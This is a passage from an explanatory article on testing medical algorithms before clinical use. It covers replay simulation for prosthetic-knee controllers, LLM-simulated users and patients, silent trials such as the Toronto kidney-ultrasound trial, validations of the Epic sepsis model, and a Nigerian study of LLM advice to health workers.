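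Even a valid bound covers only the average result for patients like those in the records. It doesn't rule out rare, severe harms, and it doesn't account for new treatment guidelines or for doctors who follow some recommendations and ignore others. Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to stay close to what clinicians already do and to let the policy offer several acceptable treatments instead of one. Both measures raise the effective sample size, but they also limit how much a policy can improve on current care. Records can provide fairly good evidence for a modest change, such as starting a vasopressor a little earlier in patients for whom many clinicians already do so. They provide the least evidence about policies that depart furthest from current practice, however high their estimated value.

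## Simulating people who react to the algorithm

Records of past care can't show how patients would respond to a program, because those patients were responding to their clinicians, and people adjust their behavior to what the program does. Someone whose artificial knee is badly aligned may lean forward and take shorter steps. A patient who gets a confusing question from a chatbot may misread it, leave out a symptom or close the window.

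Suppose $J(\pi, h)$ is the outcome when policy $\pi$ meets a person who behaves in way $h$. The person's behaviour under the new policy is $h_\pi$, but developers have only recorded $h_0$, the behaviour under an older one. If they simulate the new policy with the old behaviour, their error is

$$|J(\pi, h_\pi) - J(\pi, h_0)| \le L \cdot d(h_\pi, h_0)$$

where $d$ is the size of the change in behaviour and $L$ is the most that the outcome can change per unit of it. Robots that handle objects don't have this problem, since a cup's friction stays the same when a robot learns a new grip. Developers of devices that people wear have tried both to keep the change in behaviour small and to predict it.

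### Replaying one person's walk

Le, Posh and colleagues (2026), in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, tried to keep it small. Their device is a motorised knee and ankle for people who have lost a leg above the knee. While the foot is on the ground, each motor imitates a spring and a damper, with torque

$$\tau = K(s)\,\big(\theta - \theta^{eq}(s)\big) + B(s)\,\dot\theta$$

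Here $\theta$ is the joint's angle, and $s$ runs from 0 when the heel lands to 1 when the toe leaves the ground. The stiffness $K$, the damping $B$ and the resting angle $\theta^{eq}$ each follow a cubic curve in $s$. Two joints with three curves each give 24 coefficients to set. The standard controller takes them from able-bodied people's walking, so they may suit a particular user badly.

Three people with an above-knee amputation each walked with the standard controller for three minutes, which gave about 100 usable strides per person. In the simulator, the hip follows its recorded path exactly. The recorded ground forces push on the foot, with a correction that holds the foot near its recorded angle. Only the knee and ankle move freely, governed by physics and the controller being trained. The simulator needs no model of muscles or reflexes, because the recording already contains their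 effects.

A reinforcement learner adjusted the 24 coefficients over 5,000 to 9,000 simulated episodes. This took 16 to 29 hours of computing and did not require anyone to wear the leg. The reward was higher when the joint angles and torques were closer to those of able-bodied walkers. It also included terms for smoothness and adequate damping.

On another day, each participant tried 25 controllers from the training run. Le and colleagues included early, poor ones to see whether the simulator would predict those too. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.965, 0.963 and 0.997 for the three participants. The controller that did best on the real leg had ranked third, fifth and fourth in simulation, and it scored 42 to 59 percent better than the standard controller.

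The correlations were so high partly because the controllers varied widely. If the simulator's errors stayed the same size but the controllers differed only a quarter as much, a correlation of 0.965 would fall to about 0.68. A prosthetist choosing among the best few controllers would face roughly that lower correlation. The procedure Le and colleagues propose allows for this, since the user briefly tries the top three to five controllers instead of simply taking home the one the simulator ranks first.

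The score measures how the leg moves, not whether the user feels comfortable or steady, and it depends on how the designers weighted its parts. For the third participant, the controller with the smallest error in knee angle had a total score of −33.7, far worse than the standard controller's −9.5.

The method depends on the hip and foot moving much as they did in the recording. Across the 25 controllers, Le and colleagues found that thigh angle varied by 2.7 to 6.5 percent of its normal range and foot angle by 3.1 to 5.2 percent, compared with 10.7 to 20.6 percent for the knee and 10.3 to 11.3 percent for the ankle. This supports the assumption, though less firmly than it first appears. In degrees, the thigh varied about as much as the ankle (1.0 to 2.3 against 1.1 to 1.8), and its percentage is lower because the thigh swings through a wider arc. The measurements also come from the session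 in which participants wore the learned controllers, so they could not have reassured an ethics board beforehand, although they would help the next trial team.

The participants already knew the device and walked only on a level treadmill, at a slow 0.8 metres per second. Every other speed or slope would need a new recording and a new check that the hip stays steady. A stumble is harder to simulate because the hip abruptly departs from any recorded path. The simulator therefore provides almost no evidence about falls, which are probably the most important harm in a first trial of a prosthetic leg.

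Le and colleagues also let the algorithm learn directly on each person, starting from the standard controller. Over 50 episodes of seven strides each, the first participant's score fell from −6.2 to −10.2. The second participant's score dropped from −4.7 to −6.5, but partly recovered. The third participant's fell from −11.1 to −14.5 before discomfort ended the session at episode 35. When the algorithm started from controllers trained in simulation, performance stayed roughly the same over 25 further episodes on the person.

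The comparison somewhat favours simulation, because the direct learner had 50 episodes instead of thousands and made ten times as many updates per episode so that changes would be visible in that time. But a real user can't walk for thousands of episodes. Le and colleagues estimate that the simulated training replaced 15 to 26 hours of walking, much of it with controllers worse than the one the person already had.

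### Simulating the wearer too

Luo, Jiang and colleagues took the other approach in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained a controller entirely in simulation for a hip exoskeleton, a motorised frame that assists the wearer's legs. Their simulator included a model of the wearer's muscles and skeleton, so the simulated wearer could respond to the device during training. The controller worked on the real exoskeleton without further training.

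As Le and colleagues point out, this produced a single controller for everyone instead of one fitted to each user. Developers can train such a controller before recruiting anybody, which is an advantage for a first trial. They also avoid assuming that the wearer's hips keep moving as before, but they have to assume that the model adapts much like a real person. That may be true for typical walkers but not for someone with an unusual gait. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Wang and others, who found that simulated and real participants adapted differently while walking with an assistive device.

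The two results don't show which approach is better, because the devices differ too much. An exoskeleton wearer still has both legs and can partly resist a badly timed push. Someone with an above-knee amputation has to put their weight on the artificial joint, and their gait depends on the remaining limb and the fit of the socket. A general model of the body would probably miss these individual features, which a recording captures.

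### Simulated customers

No equations describe what someone will type next the way mechanics describes how a body moves. Developers usually have a second language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on 165 customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The program under test, called the agent, talks to the customer, looks up records and changes them under the company's rules.

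The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers and had 31 language models play them too, always with the same agent, GPT-5.2. To measure how closely the models resembled people, they compared how often certain features appeared in the messages. If a feature occurs at rate $M$ for the simulated users and $H$ for people, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's score on this feature is $2 \times 1/30 \times 100$, or about 7 out of 100.

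Averaging such scores gives four behavioural parts, $D_1$ to $D_4$. They cover style, the amount of information given at once, clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. The User-Sim Index adds two more parts:

$$USI = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - ECE) + Eval\big)$$

$ECE$ is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, calculated within groups of similarly difficult tasks. $Eval$ measures how closely the simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulated user. The other column of scores compares separate groups of participants with one another, so it shows how high a simulated user could reasonably score.

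| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given at once | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Much of the shortfall is in style, because most models were too wordy and too polite. This may matter little for a program that changes flights, but a program that questions patients depends more on whether they volunteer the important facts, so its developers should look at the separate parts of the score before the total. The behavioural parts also compare only average rates, so a simulator in which every user is moderately polite could match the average of a population where some people are very polite and others are rude.

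Simulated users often gave an order number and other details at the start of a conversation, where a person might say only that they needed help with a return. They were also less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, so a developer relying on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations but get about 36. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow their instructions.

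Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users either, except within the GPT series.

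Success is also hard to define in these tasks. The benchmark checks whether the company's database ends in the correct state. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both measures can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy even though the agent never recorded their return, while the database check can penalise an agent for solving the problem in an unexpected way.

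### Which simulator, and which people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) used the retail tasks from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed. A developer who upgraded the simulated user between two versions of a program could mistake a gain like this for a substantial improvement in the program.

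Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks covered six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs succeeded, from none to all five. With three tasks at each level, the average simulated success rate was 50 percent by design. The table gives the results for American participants who speak Standard American English and those who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

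| American participants | Agent's success, Standard American English | Agent's success, AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers and nearly 17 points too high for the oldest of them. That group had only 22 people, so its exact figure is uncertain, but the overall difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The agent succeeded in 43.5 to 46.2 percent of tasks with young participants in the other three countries, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

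Even where the averages agreed, the simulator's predictions were wrong at individual levels of difficulty. Tasks that the agent never completed in simulation succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans, and tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time. Some of this follows from sorting the tasks by their simulated results, because a group chosen for having no successes in five runs can only do the same or better next time. The sorting can't explain the differences between dialects, since everyone worked from the same set of tasks.

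The reasons for failure differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 percent of the human ones. They attributed 62.2 percent of the human failures to the user alone, who might, for example, have misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A developer working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes and might never design it to recover from a customer's mistakes.

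### Patients who leave things out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, examined what happens when people ask a language model about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions for each scenario.

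Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Everyone had to choose a response to a scenario and name the conditions behind it. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing each patient.

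| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The language models' medical knowledge was fairly good, but access to them didn't help the participants. People in the control group chose the right response about as often as people with a model, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

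In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 to 73.2 percent of conversations. In the rest, the model never received the necessary facts or misinterpreted them. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later.

An even larger loss came after the model had given a relevant suggestion. In a typical conversation, the model suggested about two possible conditions, and the user had to choose between them. Only a third of all the suggestions were correct, and users' final lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions taken together. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

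The simulated patients reproduced little of this. They named a relevant condition nearly twice as often as people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. People's choices varied much more.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. If simulated accuracy predicted human accuracy exactly, the slope between them would be 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right response and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship remains possible in some cases. Still, developers could not have used these simulated patients to find the scenarios in which people most needed help.

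### Role play, older models and short sessions

The participants in all three conversation studies were acting. In the Oxford study they had no headache and earned £2.25 whether or not they chose well. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios leave out the stress and urgency of real symptoms. A sick person might read the advice more carefully, and could answer questions that the written scenario doesn't cover. But a sick person also has to work out which sensations matter. The participants were given the relevant facts and still often left some out. Role play therefore makes the exact percentages doubtful for real patients, and it is hard to predict whether they would do better or worse. Role play is a less convincing explanation for why the models didn't help, because the control group was role-playing too.

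A more serious objection is that the models are old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. More medical knowledge could have added little to naming conditions, because the models alone already scored 94.9 percent. A newer model could help by asking better questions and ending with one clear recommendation instead of a list. The models had more room to improve at choosing the right response, where they scored only 56.3 percent alone.

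There is little newer evidence on this point. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* registers a similar randomised trial in China, which compared a language-model chatbot with conventional internet search. The registry lists the trial as completed, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

Other tests of newer systems omit the human user. In January 2026 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, they wrote 60 cases from 21 medical fields and varied details such as the patient's gender or a relative's reassurance, for a total of 960 queries. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the service underestimated the urgency of serious emergencies.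 The test covered only the model's answers to complete written cases. Real users could do worse if they leave out the decisive symptom, or better if they ignore a reassuring answer and call an ambulance.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on scripted patients. A fixed script reveals the important facts on schedule, even if the model never asks for them. For two of the cases, the researchers therefore added a simulated patient that answered only what the model asked, over four turns. They also inserted statements of unsafe plans by the patient, to see whether the model would object. A simulated patient tests questioning better than a script does, but this one was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, also one of the three models tested, and a model may communicate more easily with a copy of itself than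 with a person.

Short sessions also leave it uncertain how people will behave after longer use. Oxford participants handled at most two scenarios each, and the prosthesis users tried each controller only briefly. Over several weeks, people might learn to describe symptoms better, or they might stop questioning the answers. A prosthesis user might settle into a new gait that no longer matches the recording. A simulation based on physicians' first reactions to RL-DITR would have missed their growing acceptance of its plans. Only longer studies with people can show how their behavior changes.

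### When a simulated person is good enough

The prosthesis simulator succeeded under favourable conditions, since the simulated behaviour came from the individual who was going to use the device. Its success suggests that developers can rely on a simulated person in similar cases. A general model of a person can still help developers reject bad designs, but they first need to compare it with people from each group that will use the algorithm. The dialect results show that a comparison with only one group can be misleading.

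The new policy should also change the person's behaviour only slightly. Developers have to measure that change in the person, because the settings of the device can be a poor guide to it. Some of Le and colleagues' controllers raised the knee's damping as much as 35-fold, yet thigh angle varied by only a degree or two. As nobody can measure the reaction to a policy before someone uses it, the safest course is to approach the policy in steps. If $W_0$ holds the 24 coefficients of the standard controller and $W$ those of the learned one, a trial team could begin with

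$$W_\lambda = (1 - \lambda) W_0 + \lambda W$$

and a small $\lambda$, such as 0.1. If the hip still follows the recording, the team increases $\lambda$. If it doesn't, the team makes a new recording and trains again.

It also helps if developers can check the simulator's prediction quickly and objectively. A prosthetic leg's sensors measure the joint angles within seconds, while staff stand next to the treadmill. But the effects of bad medical advice may appear days later, at a hospital with no connection to the chatbot, and a patient who received false reassurance may rate the conversation highly.

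Simulated patients for chatbots don't yet meet any of these conditions, but they are useful for finding obvious faults and comparing many versions cheaply, provided that people then repeat some of the tests. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of human conversations that covers every domain and both easy and hard tasks, with separate conversations for improving the simulator and for judging it. Chatbot developers can collect these before any patient depends on the answers, by asking healthy volunteers to act out written scenarios. At the Oxford rate, paying 1,298 volunteers costs about £2,900. This method doesn't work for insulin controllers, because healthy volunteers can't act out having diabetes.

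## Running on live cases without affecting care

A silent trial runs an algorithm on real patients but hides its output from their clinicians, so it needs no actors or simulator. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the second of three stages. Researchers first explore existing data to form hypotheses about what an algorithm could do, then run it silently, and only then study its use in care. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto follows this pathway, and its researchers have described the silent stage in detail.

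### An ultrasound program that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and sometimes add tests that involve radiation or a catheter. A program that recognised obstruction in the first images could spare many children those tests.

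On a random fifth of the original data, the program had an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 means guessing. It flagged 92 percent of the obstructed kidneys (its sensitivity) and cleared 69 percent of the others (its specificity). From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the program on the patients' images and recorded its predictions. The researchers later looked up which children had been selected for surgery. On these 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50. The program had flagged every kidney, including 387 without an obstruction, so its sensitivity was 100 percent and its specificity zero. No child had an unnecessary test as a result, because the doctors never saw the flags.

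Kwong and colleagues suspected dataset drift, a change between the data a program learned from and the data it now receives. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the program each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The new images were also PNG files, whereas the original ones were JPEGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. The program's predictions apparently depended on traces of the file format that no doctor would notice. The researchers could not have found this in the original test, since all its images were JPEGs too.

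The 0.85 was not an independent result, because the researchers had found the remedy by experimenting on those same images. So they retrained the program on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them. They also checked sensitivity by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code, and it exceeded 90 percent in every group.

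This is good evidence that the repair worked, with two reservations. "Obstructed" meant that surgeons had decided to operate, so the program learned to predict surgeons' decisions, including any mistaken ones. The researchers also counted repeated scans of the same child as separate cases, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

### From the bedside monitor to a hidden score

Ultrasound images arrive one visit at a time, but a program that monitors patients continuously needs a live data feed, and building one is a large part of the work. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern et al., 2022) sets out a six-month protocol for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit at the same hospital. Its model uses signals from bedside monitors to estimate a child's risk of deteriorating.

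Live signals can arrive late, out of order or not at all. The team's software merges duplicate signals, fills gaps and passes the result to the model. The team checks the software by replaying old recordings and comparing the output with that of an existing version of the program. In a speed test, half of the results were ready within 4.6 seconds, but one in ten took more than 64 seconds. A one-minute delay probably matters little for a risk that builds over hours, but it would make a prosthetic knee useless.

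The software then stores each score with its time, where the treating team can't see it. Other hospitals do much the same. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a London children's hospital that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months and kept the predictions from clinicians. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a program in Amsterdam that scores the day's cardiology outpatients every morning.

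Next, the researchers compare the stored output with what happened. The London team could do this as soon as each child went home. The Amsterdam score predicts unplanned admission or death within two years, so a full comparison has to wait that long.

Predictions of deterioration are harder to check against patient records, because a nurse who notices a problem may prevent a cardiac arrest. The records then contain no arrest, and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore ask medical trainees to judge the risk. A trainee goes to the bedside, scans a code on the bed space and enters an estimate before the model's score appears. The trainee then sees the score's recent trend, corrects its last value if it seems wrong and writes down the reason. The first estimate shows what the trainee thought before the model could influence them, and the change afterwards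 measures that influence. These trainees work in the unit but are not responsible for the patients' care while taking part.

Even six months may be too short for rare events. The protocol expects up to 1,200 patients. If 2 percent of them had a cardiac arrest and the model warned of 22 of the 24 arrests, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 74 to 98 percent.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

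Turning a risk score into an alert requires a threshold, and researchers who choose it after seeing the results will make the program look better than it is. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* (2026) measured this effect in a test for drug-resistant bacteria. The test detected 49.3 percent of resistant samples with thresholds fixed in advance, but appeared to detect 69.3 percent when thresholds were chosen on the evaluation data.

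The trial team also has to decide which results would send the program back to its developers. Kwong and colleagues set their threshold for 90 percent sensitivity because clinicians considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. But a program that flagged every kidney would also meet that target, so the team needs another limit, such as a minimum specificity or a maximum number of alerts per day, and probably one for missing data. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) recommends suspending a system already in use when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside preset limits. The same limits can serve as failure criteria for a silent trial.

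If the program meets every limit, the team can plan a trial in which clinicians see the output. If it fails, the team looks for the cause, changes the program and repeats the silent trial on new patients, as happened in Toronto. Some programs will never pass, and McCradden, quoted on the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* page, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard".

### The Epic sepsis model

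Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a program for predicting sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a large test of its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent) while raising alerts for 18 percent of hospitalisations. By these figures, only about one in eight of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis.

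Part of the disagreement was over what to count as sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's measured accuracy could partly reflect the doctor's own conclusion.

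Results varied widely between hospitals too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Hospitals could not have predicted their own results from Epic's figures or each other's, but could have measured them by running the model silently for a few months.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases in each.

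| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, but the same score meant different things in different places. If Michigan had borrowed Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. A higher AUROC did not guarantee more useful alerts either. The share of flagged patients who have the disease, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is:

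$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

Here $Se$ is the sensitivity, $Sp$ the specificity and $p$ the proportion of patients with the disease. MetroHealth had better specificity than Oregon (0.96 against 0.88), but only 1.8 percent of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4 percent in Oregon. A larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were therefore false.

This validation began after the hospitals had switched the new version on. Staff received its alerts, while the old version ran silently. This complicates the results because the definition of sepsis required clinicians to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could help make a patient count as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the effect was probably small, but a silent trial before launch would have avoided it. By August 2025, Epic reported that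 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

### What silent trials usually measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, shows that the practice is uneven. According to the preprint, the reviewers found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met their criteria. Nearly all 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians established about the patient on the spot, and those that did varied in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how people would use the program or what patients and staff thought of it.

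The Toronto kidney trial shows why those omissions matter. Kwong and colleagues gave families a questionnaire, and 68 percent of the 44 respondents supported using AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace their contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The researchers used these answers to decide what to explain to families before a clinical trial. They also timed the program, which gave a prediction in under a minute. Doctors did not need to see any patient's prediction for either check.

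McCradden now leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group that is writing guidance for silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals could also use silent trials to choose risk thresholds, compare performance between local groups of patients and test how a program fits into daily work. The group prefers the term "translational trial" for this broader version, which would also consider law, cost and environmental effects. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden says the group would like silent trials to become mandatory. No formal guidelines exist yet, so a claim that a program passed a silent trial means little without the trial's thresholds, failure criteria and number of cases.

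### What changes when someone acts

A silent trial measures how well a program's output predicts events under usual care. Once clinicians act on the output, they can change those events. Suppose 20 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without an alert, and staff who receive the alert prevent half of those cases. Only 10 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the program looks half as accurate as it did in the silent trial, although it is helping. If staff learn to ignore the alerts, its measured accuracy stays the same as in the silent trial, but no patients benefit.

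The silent trial also can't show whether the right alerts are worth the wrong ones. Let $b$ be the average benefit of acting on a correct alert and $h$ the average harm of acting on a false one. Acting on alerts helps overall only if

$$PPV \cdot b > (1 - PPV) \cdot h$$

At Michigan's PPV of 13 percent, alerts would do more good than harm only if the harm from a false alert, $h$, were less than about a seventh of the benefit from a correct one, $b$. Running the program with its output hidden measures the PPV but not $b$ or $h$. It also doesn't show how patients and their families would respond to the results. Parents who hear that a program has predicted surgery may ask for it sooner, and some may refuse further tests after a reassuring result.

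A silent trial leaves out even more when a program recommends treatment. For an insulin policy, it could show where the policy's doses differ from those doctors choose and whether the policy still works when readings are late or missing. But, like recorded data, the trial could not show the effects of the policy's doses.

HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, of which researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

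### Advice that changed plans but not treatment

Staff can use a model's output on care plans that nobody carries out, which shows how they respond to it without exposing patients to the result. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Community health workers, who have three years of training, examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided all the treatment. The health workers told patients nothing about their diagnosis, so the model's advice was never used in care, whereas it has been in trials in Kenya.

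Afterwards the physician compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. At first, a software error always showed physicians the original plan before the revised one, so the blinded comparison uses the 491 visits after the researchers fixed the error.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions in 54 percent of cases and diagnoses in 41 percent. The physicians saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. They found an error in about 64 percent of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted needed medicines slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. The health workers nevertheless said in 95 percent of cases that the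 model had helped them give better care.

Academic physicians who read the notes without meeting the patients viewed the revised plans more favourably than the treating physicians did. They reviewed 59 cases, which Abaluck and colleagues had chosen because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic physicians found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. In the treating physicians' ratings of the same cases, the drop was about 4 points, which could again be due to chance. With so few cases, the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

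Much of the difference between the academic reviewers and the treating physicians came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the reviewers valued the extra treatment more. Either group could be right. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better. The treating physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that the treatment would work for them.

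Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on either group's opinion. The advice led health workers to skip 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. The study found no significant improvement in detecting any of the three conditions or in matching treatment to them.

The study also tested an assumption behind many supervised trials, that a professional will filter out bad advice. The health workers followed about 37 percent of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, and 34 percent of those that would have moved it further away. They barely distinguished good advice from bad by this measure, though the physician's plan is an imperfect standard. More experienced clinicians or a newer language model might do better. Health workers might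 also behave differently when patients press them for a prescription, which could not happen here because they weren't prescribing anything.

### When a hidden output reveals a danger

Suppose a hidden score rises sharply for a child in intensive care, and the treating team seems unconcerned. A researcher who says nothing may be watching a preventable death, but warning the team would change the child's care based on an untested program.

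There are good reasons not to act on the score alone. In the first Toronto kidney trial, a researcher who passed on every warning would have reported all 523 kidneys. Even with Michigan's updated sepsis model, about seven in eight warnings would have been false at the threshold in the table, and each false warning takes a clinician's attention away from another patient. These reasons don't apply when the score leads someone to a fact that matters however accurate the program is, such as a dangerous blood result that nobody has opened. A clinician who learns of such a fact should report it, just as they would outside a trial.

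Some teams can avoid the problem by not looking at the output until the outcomes are known. This is easier to defend for a kidney program, where the child will have another ultrasound within months, than in intensive care, where a patient can die within the hour. The Nigerian researchers had the treating physicians review the extra test results within a day or two and flag patients who needed follow-up. In the Toronto intensive care protocol, the trainees form their own view of the child before they see the score, so they may have reasons for concern that don't depend on the model.

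A trial team could also appoint a clinician from outside the treating team to check the patient's chart whenever a score passes a very high limit. If the chart confirms a danger, this clinician tells the treating team about the finding but not the score. The researchers should record every intervention and keep those patients in the analysis, marked separately. Removing them would discard the model's highest-risk predictions, and counting a rescued patient as a false alarm would treat a correct prediction as an error.

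Hiding a model's warnings from staff becomes harder to justify as results accumulate. If the warnings have preceded several deaths that staff did not expect, the researchers can no longer say they know nothing about the model's accuracy. They should therefore plan at least one early look at the data, with a rule for ending the silent period if the warnings prove reliable. They would still not know whether acting on a warning helps patients, so the next step would be a supervised trial, not routine use.

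## What clinical trial ethics requires before first exposure

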